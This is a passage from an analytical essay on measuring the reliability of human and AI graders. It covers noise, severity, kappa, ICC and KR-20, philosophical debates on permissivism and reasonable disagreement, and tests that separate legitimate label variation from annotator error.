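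The coefficient also depends on what the user wants to generalize to. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, studied 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese. For the email-writing tasks, the reliability of one human rater was 0.85 for predicting whether another rater would rank the same emails similarly, but 0.54 for predicting whether another rater would rank the students similarly on a different email task. The raters and grades were the same in both cases, but the second coefficient was lower because some students did better on one task than on another.

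As in a noise audit, splitting the residual requires the same grader to score the same answer more than once. Suppose an answer's average score and a grader's usual severity predict a 6, but the grader gives a 4. That single grade can't show whether the grader dislikes that particular answer or made a slip. Adding more answers or graders doesn't help, because each new grade has the same ambiguity.

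The undivided part of the variance can be large. *Validity, reliability and feasibility of a new observation rating tool* examined two forms for rating medical students' clinical reasoning. Random error and the interaction of student, rater and item, which the researchers could not separate, together made up 33% of the variance on one form and 40% on the other. The researchers could still calculate that six raters on one form, or seven on the other, would bring reliability above 0.7, because adding raters averages out both the error and the interaction. But they couldn't tell whether training raters to be more careful would help.

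Repeated scores from a model show how consistent it is only if the model generates each score anew. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, collected three scores from each model grader for each answer and found that 99.8% of the repeats were at first byte-identical, because the service between Anand and the models had stored the first reply and returned it again. Anyone who missed this would have concluded that the graders were perfectly consistent.

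### One coefficient, two opposite situations

The table of 100 answers has two different explanations. In the first, every answer has one correct grade and the graders are careless. About 91 answers deserve to pass and 9 deserve to fail, and each grader independently gets one in eight wrong. On average, both graders pass 70 answers, both fail 8, and they disagree on 22.

In the second, neither grader makes any mistakes. Both pass 70 clearly good answers and fail 8 clearly bad ones. The remaining 22 are replies to patients whose urgency is debatable. Of these, 11 send the patient to the emergency department and 11 recommend waiting for an appointment. The first grader thinks a missed emergency is far worse than a needless trip, so she passes the replies that send the patient to the emergency department and fails those that recommend waiting. The other grader weighs the two outcomes differently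 and does the reverse, which is also defensible.

Percent agreement is 78% and kappa is 0.29 in both situations, but the right responses are opposite. Careless graders need more time or better training, and averaging the scores of several of them brings the result closer to the correct score. Averaging the careful graders' scores gives each of the 22 disputed replies half a mark, which neither grader thinks it deserves. The size of the disagreement doesn't distinguish the two situations either, since 22% is close to the rate at which physicians disagreed in HealthBench.

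Asking both graders to grade the same work again would separate these two cases. The careless graders would match their own earlier grades only 78% of the time, no more often than they match each other, while the careful graders would match their own every time. But stable disagreement isn't always legitimate, because a grader who has misread the instructions will also give the same grades twice.

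Anand found two similar kappas with different causes while checking how AI papers describe their evaluations. Two models coded whether each paper said that it had repeated its evaluation, and their kappa was 0.47. A person then coded 30 of the papers without seeing the models' answers, agreed with the first model on all but one, and did not agree closely with the second. Anand concluded that the second model had simply been wrong. On another question, whether a paper identified the exact version of the model it used as a grader, the kappa between the person and a model was 0.45. They disagreed because the person had a looser standard for what counted as an exact version. One person and 30 papers are not much evidence, but Anand could not have distinguished the two causes from the kappas alone.

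### How reliable AI graders are

Model graders often give the same answer different ratings when they score it again. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had twelve openly available models rate responses to 5,000 prompts, scoring each response ten times at a moderately high randomness setting. The most consistent models gave their most common rating 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent 40–50%. If a model gives its most common rating 75% of the time, two new ratings of the same answer will match at most 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The ratings also bunched near the top of the scale. Some of the most consistent models gave even the responses marked as worse in the dataset an average between 7 and 8 out of 10, so a one-point change can reverse the order of two answers.

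Other studies of older models found similar instability. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Their ICCs were 0.58 and 0.77, so 42% and 23% of the variance in their scores was noise. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent grader on MT-Bench's conversational questions gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time, and its alpha was 0.56, below the common threshold of 0.8 for good agreement.

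This part of the noise is fairly easy to remove. Girrbach and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, which gives the same score every time. Sunkavalli set the models' randomness to zero, which removed between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeats, depending on the model. But no model's average severity moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

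In Sunkavalli's pre-registered audit, severity was the larger problem. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it, a gap of 219 points. Yet all twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Constant shifts don't affect a correlation, so a grader could take 200 points off every essay without changing its correlation with the human scores.

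The human reference for these essays was weak, a single score from public correction websites with no record of who gave it. This leaves it unclear how harsh any model was by human standards, but it doesn't affect the gap between models. Sunkavalli also used English essays that two trained people had scored. Their averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the models' averages were spread over 15–33% of it. Eleven models will spread more widely than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' standard deviation was still 8 to 15 times as large.

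Differences of this size matter when a decision depends on the score. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays even though their human scores were passing. Sunkavalli then used 100 essays with human scores to estimate the model's average shift and corrected for it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but 16% of the essays now passed when they should have failed. The correction removes level noise but not the model's reactions to particular essays. It also stops working when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched between them might think its students had become much worse writers.

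Other graders differ mainly in how they rank answers. The seven models Song and colleagues tested differed less in average severity than the two human raters did, but they ranked the students less consistently. With two raters and two tasks of each type, reliability was 0.81 for the humans and 0.71 for the models. *MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark, reports rank correlations between its three graders nearly identical to their alphas. If the graders had differed only in severity, they would have agreed on the ranking, and the rank correlations would have been higher than the alphas. Correcting for severity would therefore not have helped much.

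Benchmarks usually compare AI systems, and for that purpose the important interaction is between grader and system, when a grader consistently favors some systems over others. More questions don't reduce it. Anand shows that with a single grader, reliability can never exceed

σ²_systems / (σ²_systems + σ²_system × grader)

however many questions the benchmark has. For MT-Bench questions with a 0–5 rubric, this ceiling was 0.60 when Anand counted nine possible graders, including an outdated model and a deliberately weak one. It was 0.80 with only the six current models. The form of the question mattered more. When graders chose the better of two answers instead of giving scores, the ceiling rose to 0.99, although an estimate from eleven systems is imprecise. That format brings a bias of its own, as a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

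*CyclicJudge* measured how often relying on a single grader changes the winner. It repeatedly sampled five graders' scores for five models on MT-Bench, using the panel's average as the reference. A single grader picked a different winner from the panel in 51% of the samples. Rotating the five graders across the questions, with the same number of calls, reduced this to 20%. One of the graders, Qwen 2.5 7B, ranked itself joint first, though the panel ranked it last.

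### When the coefficient describes the answers

Repeated grading and extra graders cost money, so it is tempting to use a coefficient that needs neither. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, argued in September 2026 that such coefficients can describe the set of answers while appearing to describe the grader. One of them, KR-20, comes from exam research. It measures whether answers that meet one item on a checklist tend to meet the other items too:

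KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − Σ p_j(1 − p_j) / s²)

K is the number of items, p_j is the share of answers that meet item j, and s² is the variance of the total scores, so the formula has no term for the grader.

Zhu constructed 210 short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist items was known in advance, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. In the 180 answers with usable output, the model got 4.72% of the verdicts wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A perfect grader would therefore also have scored a mediocre 0.52, so this value does not measure the model's reliability.

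Zhu points out that the near-identical values are partly a coincidence. Scattered errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to 0.47, but the model's errors clustered in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. In Zhu's simulations, which are better evidence, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 at a fixed error rate of 4.72%, depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. Graders with 10% and 20% error rates got almost the same coefficient when the second graded a more varied set of answers.

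Zhu concludes that a claim about the grader requires either correct labels or some variation in the grader, such as different wordings of its instructions. Labels also give a more useful result because they show which way the grader errs. Haiku credited answers with 10.4% of the items they lacked and missed only 0.1% of the items they contained, so its scores were too generous. Those rates come from one model and from artificial answers that repeat the checklist's sentences. The objection to KR-20 follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on these rates.

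Zhu makes a related criticism of *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026). That paper does vary the grader, by adding typos, line breaks and synonyms to its instructions. It then estimates how much of the variance in the samples' estimated quality reflects real differences, and treats a share below 0.7 as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu replies that the share also depends on how much the samples differ. The sentencing example supports Zhu, because the ICC there fell from 0.81 to 0.20 with no change in the judges. A fixed threshold is therefore hard to defend. Comparing several models on the same samples is safer, although clustered errors could still make one of them look more reliable than it is.

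ICCs and alphas from repeated grading have a milder form of the problem. The repeats isolate the grader's noise, but the coefficients compare that noise with the total variance, which also depends on how much the answers differ. *Rating Roulette*, for example, found that models agreed with themselves well on the coherence of summaries and very poorly on their fluency. The models may have been more erratic about fluency, or nearly all the summaries may have been fluent, leaving little real difference to detect. Reporting the noise in points on the scale, next to the coefficient, would help readers tell these explanations apart.

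### Subtracting the grader's noise

Grader noise can easily pass for inconsistency in the model under test. Suppose a model answers the same question many times, a grader scores each answer once, and the scores have a variance of 1.0. The grader then scores one of those answers many times, and those scores have a variance of 0.6. If the two sources are independent, their variances add:

variance across runs = model variance + grader variance
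1.0 = 0.4 + 0.6

The model accounts for only 0.4 of the variance, which is 1.0 minus 0.6. Standard deviations can't be subtracted this way. If 1.0 and 0.6 were standard deviations, the model's share would be √(1.0² − 0.6²), or 0.8.

It is better to regrade several answers, because a grader may score a clearly bad answer consistently but a borderline one erratically. If the grader scores every answer three times and we use the averages, the grader's contribution falls to 0.2 and the variance across runs falls to 0.6, which again leaves 0.4. With 20 runs and roughly bell-shaped scores, a variance of 1.0 has a standard error of about 0.32, nearly as large as the 0.4 we want to measure. Evaluators therefore have to combine many questions before they can say much about a model's consistency.

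*CyclicJudge* shows how much apparent inconsistency can come from grading. Five graders scored ten answers per question from each model. For the three strongest models, the estimated variance between runs was between 0 and 0.08, while the residual was between 0.56 and 0.83. Someone using a single grader could have mistaken much of that residual for inconsistency in the models. Some of it, however, would not have varied between runs. Each grader scored each answer only once, so the residual also includes the graders' stable reactions to particular questions, which are the same for every run of a question.

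Regrading doesn't catch every fault of the grader. If a grader prefers long answers, two equally good runs of different lengths will get different scores every time. The subtraction then counts the grader's preference as inconsistency in the model, and only a second grader with different preferences would expose the error. Scores can also hide real inconsistency. A model may tell the same patient to see a doctor within a week in one run and to go to the emergency department in the next, and get 8 out of 10 both times. Its scores then have zero variance even though its advice changed.

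## What makes disagreement legitimate

A grader who gives 8 out of 10 both to "see a doctor within a week" and to "go to the emergency department" treats the two answers as equally acceptable. The usual defense of such a grade is that good physicians also split on these cases. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Competent experts gave different answers to the question.
2. They had the same information.
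3. None of them made a slip of fact or reasoning.

Therefore, each of their answers is acceptable.

All three premises are hard to establish, and even together they don't yield the conclusion.

### Testing the argument

A competent person can still give an unreasonable answer. In *Permissivism*, a survey of the philosophical debate about rational disagreement, Smith (2023) reports Nathan Ballantyne's suggestion that stories about reasonable disagreement can mislead our intuitions because they usually introduce the people as thoughtful and well informed. Readers then agree that both people are reasonable without judging whether both beliefs are reasonable in this case. We could make the same mistake with a panel of eminent cardiologists if we accepted their answers as reasonable because of their expertise. Experts may also only appear to disagree because they interpreted an ambiguous question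 differently.

Experts who read the same file still bring different knowledge to it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman says the same of jurors, who hear the same testimony but have had different evidence throughout their lives. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, doubts that such differences explain every disagreement. Paleontologists have disagreed about what killed the dinosaurs, although the relevant evidence is in books and papers that all of them can read. She adds that if small differences in life experience counted as relevant evidence, we could no longer say that a paleontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who has visited more grocery stores.

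Her reply works less well for medicine, where much of what a physician knows comes from patients and never reaches a journal. Suppose two physicians disagree about a case, and only one has seen several patients with the same symptoms deteriorate overnight. Both may answer reasonably given what they know. But their disagreement doesn't show that their combined knowledge would support both answers. They would have to talk to each other to find out.

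"None of them made a slip" usually means that nobody found one. Gemini misread the definition of acute kidney injury, but nobody could have told this from its recommendation, which matched that of models with better reasons. People can also reason badly without making a slip, for instance by getting every fact right but giving far too much weight to one reassuring test.

Two conflicting conclusions can both be unacceptable even when all three premises are true. The philosopher Richard Feldman describes a detective who has strong evidence against each of two suspects and knows that only one can be guilty. Two detectives with this evidence could accuse different suspects without getting any fact wrong. But evidence against one suspect is evidence for the innocence of the other, so Feldman concludes that both detectives should suspend judgment.

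The argument therefore needs another premise, that either the same evidence can support more than one answer or the answer depends on values on which competent people may differ. Even then, "acceptable" can't mean "true" in a case like this one, since one of the suspects is innocent.

### Can the same evidence support different answers?

Permissivism is the view that the same body of evidence can sometimes support more than one attitude toward a claim. The opposing view, uniqueness, is that a body of evidence supports only one attitude toward any claim: belief, disbelief or suspension of judgment. On a stricter version, the evidence supports only one exact degree of confidence. In answers published by the University of Rochester, Feldman relies on uniqueness to argue that the two sides of a dispute over the same evidence can't both be reasonable, however careful and sincere they are.

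Roger White's 2005 paper "Epistemic Permissiveness" began the current debate with a thought experiment, which Smith recounts. You know nothing about some claim and take one of two pills at random. One would make you believe the claim and the other would make you disbelieve it. If you remember where your belief came from, you should give it up, because the opposite belief is just as likely to be true. White argues that permissivists are in the same position. If they think the evidence makes both beliefs rational, they have no more reason to trust the one they hold than its opposite.

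The comparison assumes that reasoning which could have gone either way is no more reliable than a coin toss. Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec answer with a case called the Reasoning Room, which Smith also describes. Ten people have the same evidence but different methods of reasoning. On every question, nine of them agree and are right, and the tenth is wrong. Nobody can predict who will be wrong, and over time each person is wrong equally often. Each method is therefore right 90% of the time, so each person has good reason to trust their own, even though an equally reliable method will sometimes give the opposite answer.

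The Reasoning Room helps permissivists less once people compare answers. If two of the ten find that they disagree, one of them must be the person who got it wrong, and each now has only a 50% chance of being right. Smith argues that two people with equally reliable methods who learn that they disagree should both suspend judgment. A grader comparing conflicting answers already knows about the disagreement. The case is also a reason to mark reasoning separately from answers, because the person who got it wrong used a method that is right 90% of the time.

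Uniqueness also has difficulties. Schoenfield asks how many black ravens you have to see, with no exceptions, before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. On the uniqueness view there must be an exact number, so that 28 ravens might be enough and 27 too few. She finds it implausible that anyone could recognize such a number by reasoning. Defenders of uniqueness can reply that the one rational response is sometimes a range of confidence, such as 40% to 60%, but then the exact ends of the range need explaining too.

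Feldman's version also faces the objection that completely shared evidence is unrealistic in the disputes he discusses. *Religious Disagreements and Epistemic Rationality* (2013) raises this objection on the grounds that people with different starting points will differ over what the evidence is and how to weigh it. Feldman answers that starting points are open to discussion too, and that people who can't give a reason for preferring their own starting point shouldn't rely on it.

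Schoenfield thinks this demands too much. In her version of permissivism, people can rationally disagree because they have different epistemic standards, which are ways of forming beliefs from evidence that they expect to lead them to the truth. She uses this to answer White, arguing that a person who trusts her standards has a reason to refuse a pill that would bypass or replace them. That person can't justify her standards without using them, but a defender of uniqueness has the same problem with their own.

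According to Smith, David Christensen objects that this requires an odd attitude toward other people. I would have to regard your standards as fully rational but less likely than mine to reach the truth, as if I had a route to the truth other than responding rationally to the evidence. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, also argues that appealing to standards doesn't solve the problem. Scoring raises a further difficulty, because Schoenfield concedes that the pill and the evidence may look equally good from a neutral standpoint. Her theory explains why each expert may keep an opinion, but a benchmark's author is supposed to take the neutral standpoint.

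Thomas Kelly's defense of permissivism starts from an observation by William James. We want to believe truths and we want to avoid errors, and these goals conflict. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point, a false belief costs *w* points, and suspending judgment earns nothing. If the claim has probability *p*, believing it has an expected score of *p* − *w*(1 − *p*), which is positive when

*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

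If *p* is 0.7, someone who sets *w* at 1 needs a probability above 0.5, so they believe the claim. Someone who sets *w* at 4 needs a probability above 0.8, so they suspend judgment. Neither has misread the evidence. But different values of *w* don't justify one expert answering "yes" and another "no", because no sensible value makes "no" the better answer to a claim that is probably true.

Kelly suggests that the argument extends to degrees of confidence. Two people who have seen the same polls might put a Democrat's chance of winning at 0.7 and 0.6, because one cares more about avoiding error. Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, who notes that Kelly doesn't fully endorse the argument, shows that it fails on the standard theory of accuracy. That theory allows only measures on which a rational person expects her own degree of confidence to be the most accurate. One such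 measure penalizes confidence *x* by its squared distance from the truth, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If your evidence makes the probability *p*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *x*)² + (1 − *p*)*x*²

and it is smallest when *x* equals *p*. Other permitted measures punish large errors more or less severely, but all of them have their best value at the same point. A person whose evidence points to 0.7 therefore gains nothing by moving to 0.6, however much she fears being wrong. If Horowitz is right, different attitudes to error can justify different answers, such as "yes" and "I can't tell", but not different probabilities.

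Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, defend uniqueness by appealing to the practical value of calling beliefs rational. In Smith's summary, they argue that this practice lets us rely on other people's testimony, which works best if every rational person follows the same reliable rules. Smith replies that a community with several methods is better protected if one of them turns out to be unreliable. Smith's reply is also a reason not to train every model to reason in the same way, or to choose a panel of experts who all do.

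Permissivists claim only that some evidence supports more than one attitude toward the same claim. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* argues that they then have to explain why some evidence does this and other evidence doesn't. Scorers face that question whichever theory they prefer, because they have to decide which disagreements to accept.

### Values and taste

Some disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about the evidence. In *Political Liberalism*, the philosopher John Rawls wrote that people who use their reason freely will normally arrive at reasonable but incompatible moral and religious outlooks. He called the causes the burdens of judgment. Evidence can be complex and conflicting, concepts are vague in borderline cases, and people weigh considerations differently, partly because they have led different lives. Different kinds of moral considerations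 may also support both sides of a question.

Rawls asked how people with such differences can live under shared institutions. His account explains why careful people go on disagreeing, but doesn't show that their conclusions are equally well supported. Allan Hazlett defends the stronger view that people can disagree about religion or politics and still recognize each other as reasonable.

Most tests of moral reasoning in AI leave little room for legitimate disagreement. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that 52 compared models' verdicts with a reference answer, while only 10 assessed whether a verdict was reasonable. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, there is often no single correct moral answer to compare with. Disagreement alone doesn't show this, since detectives can disagree even when one suspect really is guilty. But their criticism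 holds even if a moral question has a true answer, because a vote of crowdworkers or experts is a poor way to find it.

Disagreements about taste differ from the dispute about the dinosaurs, in which at most one side is right, even if both are rational. If one person says licorice is delicious and another says it isn't, they seem to contradict each other, yet neither seems to be mistaken. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement. Some deny that it exists, because each person may only be reporting a personal reaction, in which case they don't contradict each other. Either way, it makes no sense to mark one of them wrong.

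Few professional questions are purely a matter of taste, but many are partly so. Two editors may prefer different openings for a report without either being wrong. But if one defends her choice by saying that readers will understand it faster, she is making a claim that could be tested.

### Four sources and how to score them

When answers still differ after competent checking, the cause is usually an underspecified question, weak evidence, different weightings of values, or different standards for how much evidence is enough. Each of these causes calls for different treatment.

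When a question is underspecified, the scorer can add the missing detail, or judge each answer under its own assumptions and give credit for stating them. Deciding which assumptions to allow is difficult. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit but doesn't say where she lives. Two lawyers answer under the laws of different countries, and both get the law right. If her message gives the rent in pounds, an answer under Californian law should lose marks even though it is correct for some tenants, because a competent lawyer would have noticed the currency. If the rent is in dollars, several countries remain possible, and the best reply may be to ask where she lives.

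People may have to act even when the evidence is too weak to show which option is right. In Feldman's example, travelers reach a fork in the road that isn't on the map. They can reasonably take either path, but they can't reasonably believe that theirs is the correct one. Likewise, a scorer can accept a reply that recommends either of two treatments nobody has compared, but mark down a reply that says one is known to work better.

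Probabilities are harder, because estimating one often requires choosing a comparison group. For example, a 70-year-old marathon runner is considering an operation. Serious complications affect 12% of patients her age and 4% of very fit patients, and no study covers very fit 70-year-olds. One surgeon tells her that her risk is 12%, and another says 4%. The surgeon Rob Parisien argues that there can be more than one defensible way to place a patient in a group, so such differences can be rational. A defender of uniqueness might say that both surgeons are too sure of themselves and should give a range. A scorer can give either figure full marks without settling this, but only if the reply specifies the comparison group and notes that no study matches the patient.

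Two experts who agree on the probabilities can still give different advice because they weigh the outcomes differently. The two physicians in the triage example both put the chance of an emergency at 5% but differed on how much worse a missed emergency is than a needless trip. The scorer should be strict about the 5% and lenient about the weight. But if the patient has said which outcome she fears more, her weights matter more than the physician's, and an answer that ignores them is worse.

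A physician who thinks a missed emergency is 1,000 times as bad as a needless trip to the emergency department should send in anyone whose chance of an emergency is above about 0.1%. No calculation can prove that 1,000-to-1 weighting wrong, but if every physician used it, emergency departments would fill with people who don't need them, and patients with real emergencies would wait longer. The physician presumably cares about those patients too, so a scorer can criticize the weighting by appealing to the physician's own values. A scorer who rejects the weighting is making a value judgment and should say so.

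Experts can also agree on a probability but disagree about whether it is high enough to justify a verdict. Scorers can check for this by asking for the probability and the verdict separately. If the question sets a standard, the scorer can apply it, but standards are often vague. Suppose two jurors both think there is a 92% chance that a defendant is guilty. One thinks 90% is enough to remove reasonable doubt and votes to convict, while the other requires 97% and votes to acquit. Neither has clearly misapplied the legal standard, because it is stated in words, not as a percentage.

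The jurors' disagreement may really be about values. By the formula for *w*, a threshold of 90% implies that a wrongful conviction is 9 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and a threshold of 97% implies that it is about 32 times as bad. The sources of disagreement can therefore overlap, and an expert may not know which one is causing it.

One experiment suggests that experts' own accounts of their standards are of limited help. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, asked nine experts who rated business proposals to describe how they assigned their scores. They adjusted a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to imitate each expert. Adding the stated criteria to a description of the expert's background made the model match the expert's scores less often for seven of the nine experts and more often for one. The experts may have been unable to put their real standards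 into words, but they wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, and the model may have failed to use them.

### Human label variation

Researchers who train language models pay people, known as annotators, to label texts, for example as hateful or harmless. They have traditionally kept the majority label and discarded the rest as noise, which makes a text on which annotators split six to four look the same as one on which all ten agreed. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued in 2015 that such splits are informative because they can show that a text is ambiguous. In 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for differing labels that are each plausible, as opposed to errors caused by, for example, misreading the instructions.

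Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, go further and argue that this variation is worth preserving for its own sake. Chatbots now learn from labels which replies people prefer, and a majority label can erase the values of the minority. They cite a study of two preference datasets in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples and pure annotation error accounted for less than a quarter of those disagreements. When an institution must reach a single decision, Xu and colleagues suggest recording the other views alongside it, as courts do with dissenting opinions.

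The argument for preserving disagreement is much stronger for preferences than for facts. A developer who finds that four in ten people prefer a blunt reply has learned something true about them. But if four in ten physicians misremember a drug's maximum dose, a model trained to reproduce that split learns to give dangerous advice. The distinction between variation and annotation error also leaves out bad reasoning. Xu and colleagues give sloppiness, misunderstood instructions and technical problems as examples of error. A careful annotator who understands the task can still reason badly and produce a label that fits none of these examples but isn't worth preserving.

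Treating disagreement as legitimate can also excuse poor work. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) warn that a set of labels can contain both plausible variation and error, and that it is easy to reason in a circle about which is which, by taking disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective and then using that subjectivity to justify the disagreement. By that reasoning, a company that hires careless annotators would find its task more subjective than a company that hires careful ones. Plank is an author of both papers, so they don't represent opposing views. Researchers can value legitimate variation and still require evidence, beyond the disagreement itself, that a particular label is legitimate.

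### A working definition

For scoring purposes, a disagreement is legitimate if each answer meets three conditions. The answer addresses a reading of the question that the wording and context allow. Competent people with all the relevant information check its facts and reasoning and find no error. It also claims no more certainty than the evidence supports. Answers that differ because of values can pass this check, but the checkers should be able to identify where in the reasoning those values matter.

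Both sides of the philosophical dispute can use this definition. A permissivist can say that the surviving answers are all rational, while a defender of uniqueness can say that at most one is and that nobody can yet tell which. Schoenfield, in *What Is at Stake in the Permissivism Debate?*, suggests that on some views the dispute is close to merely verbal. On either view, a disagreement counts as legitimate only provisionally, because a later check may find an error that earlier ones missed.

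The definition is stricter than the argument from competent experts. The two detectives fail it if each declares a different suspect guilty, because both claim too much certainty. They could pass if they instead disagreed about which suspect to question first. An answer can pass or fail regardless of whether a lone dissenter or a large majority of experts supports it.

Unanimous answers can still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B, answer each medical exam question eight times. On the MedQA benchmark, all eight answers agreed at the first attempt for 746 questions, and 100 of these (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, where the system did little better than guessing, 79.0% of such answers were wrong. Eight runs of one model share the same training, so they are more likely to make the same mistake than eight people are.

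Human experts also learn from the same textbooks and guidelines. Suppose three physicians answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 51.2% of the questions and all three are wrong on 0.8%, so only about 1.5% of their unanimous answers are wrong. Now suppose an outdated guideline leads all three to the wrong answer on 5% of the questions, and nothing changes on the others. Then about 11% of their unanimous answers are wrong.

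## Tests that separate legitimate disagreement from error

The working definition of legitimate disagreement requires someone competent to check each answer. Researchers have tried four tests that do part of this checking: annotators rejudge their own reasons after a delay, graders discuss their scores, evaluators examine whether disagreement depends on missing information, and graders mark every rating they find reasonable. Their studies mostly concern labels and grades, so the tests need some adapting before anyone can use them on a model's advice.

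### Judging one's own reasons later

People sometimes reject their own reasoning when they return to it after a few weeks, and *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) bases a test for error on this. Its annotators did natural language inference: they read two statements, assumed the first was true, and decided whether the second was then true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The 500 pairs of statements came from a collection in which the original annotators had disagreed, so they should produce more disagreement than ordinary pairs.

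The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. They could choose more than one label for a pair and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 reasons. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the reasons for each pair, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepted their own reason.

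In one pair, the first statement was that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second was that they can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the first statement gives only a lower limit. One chose contradiction because the price was 5 or 6 cents, not $5, and another chose entailment. A month or more later, the annotator who chose contradiction and the one who chose entailment each rejected their own reasons, so both labels count as errors. But two of the other annotators accepted the reason for contradiction, even though its author no longer did.

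| | All reasons | Reasons their authors still accepted | Reasons most of the other annotators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of reasons | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per pair | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Annotators still accepted 88.6% of their own reasons. Of the 878 different labels they had given across the 500 pairs, 129 (14.7%) turned out to be errors. Even without those labels, alpha was only 0.50, so most of the disagreement did not come from mistakes the annotators could recognize. The alpha of 0.69 in the last column is less informative, because removing labels that other annotators reject raises agreement whether or not those labels were wrong.

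The test also shows that an unpopular label is often not an error. Each pair had labels from 100 crowdworkers. Weber-Genzel and colleagues took the 100 labels with the least crowd support and found that 35 were errors, as later judged by the annotators who had chosen them. Chance alone would give about 15. For each of the other 65, at least one annotator who had chosen the label still stood by the reason. The judgments of the other three annotators were a better guide, and 47 of the 100 labels they supported least were errors. GPT-4 read the reasons and estimated how likely each was to make sense, and 46 of the 100 labels it rated lowest were errors.

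Whether someone rejects a reason may depend more on the person than on the reason. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, reanalyzed the data and estimated how much the chance of rejecting one's own reason varied between annotators and between pairs of statements. The standard deviation, in log-odds, was 1.19 for annotators and 0.05 for pairs. On these estimates, a typical annotator rejects about 7% of their own reasons, one who is a standard deviation stricter rejects about 21%, and one who is a standard deviation more lenient rejects about 2%. Four annotators are too few to measure the spread between them precisely, but it is clearly much larger than the spread between pairs.

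Careless writing probably does not explain why the stricter annotators rejected more of their own reasons. When Chew and colleagues analyzed everyone's judgments of everyone's reasons, the standard deviation was 1.08 between judges and only 0.13 between writers. The annotators therefore wrote reasons of about equal quality but judged them by different standards. This is level noise in the test itself, because the same label can count as legitimate or as an error depending on how strict its author is.

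The odds that annotators rejected their own reasons were also about a third lower on ambiguous pairs. We would expect this if disagreement about ambiguous statements is mostly legitimate. But Chew and colleagues identified the ambiguous pairs from the annotations themselves, which may account for part of the relationship. Someone who misreads an ambiguous statement the same way twice will also stand by the label. A rejection is therefore stronger evidence than an approval, because an annotator who rejects a reason no longer thinks it supports the label, while one who approves it may have repeated a mistake.

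Each human annotator spent about 41 hours on the two rounds, which gives researchers an incentive to use models instead. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) had four openly available models write reasons for the same 500 pairs and then judge those reasons. The instructions allowed a model to decline if no reasonable justification existed for a label, but the models hardly ever did. Three of them wrote reasons for an average of 3.00 of the three possible labels per pair, and the fourth for 2.87. The human annotators averaged 1.76.

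The models then scored each reason from 0 to 1 for how well it supported the label. The scores depended heavily on whether a model scored each reason alone or alongside reasons for the other labels. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, gave its own reasons an average of 0.80 when it scored them alone, but 0.50 when it scored them alongside the others. A model may therefore need to compare competing arguments to identify a weak one.

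Even so, the models' scores did not reliably identify the errors that the annotators had found. Among the 100 labels that a model scored lowest, between 12 and 31 were errors, depending on the model and how much information it was given. A random selection would have contained about 15. This comparison may be too harsh on the models, because the model and the annotator were judging different reasons. If an annotator chose neutral for a bad reason and later rejected that reason, but the model found a good reason for neutral, then rejecting the reason and keeping the label were both correct.

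Zuo and colleagues also tested whether removing the rejected labels helps to train a small model to predict the crowd's labels. For one of the two small models, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.625 before they removed any labels. It fell to 0.613 after they removed the labels that the human authors had rejected, and rose to between 0.629 and 0.676 after they removed the labels that the large models had rejected. But on a measure that compares the whole spread of labels with the crowd's, removing the labels that the large models had rejected made the match worse in eleven of twelve versions. Crowdworkers also make mistakes, so a better match with their labels doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong.

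### Discussing the scores

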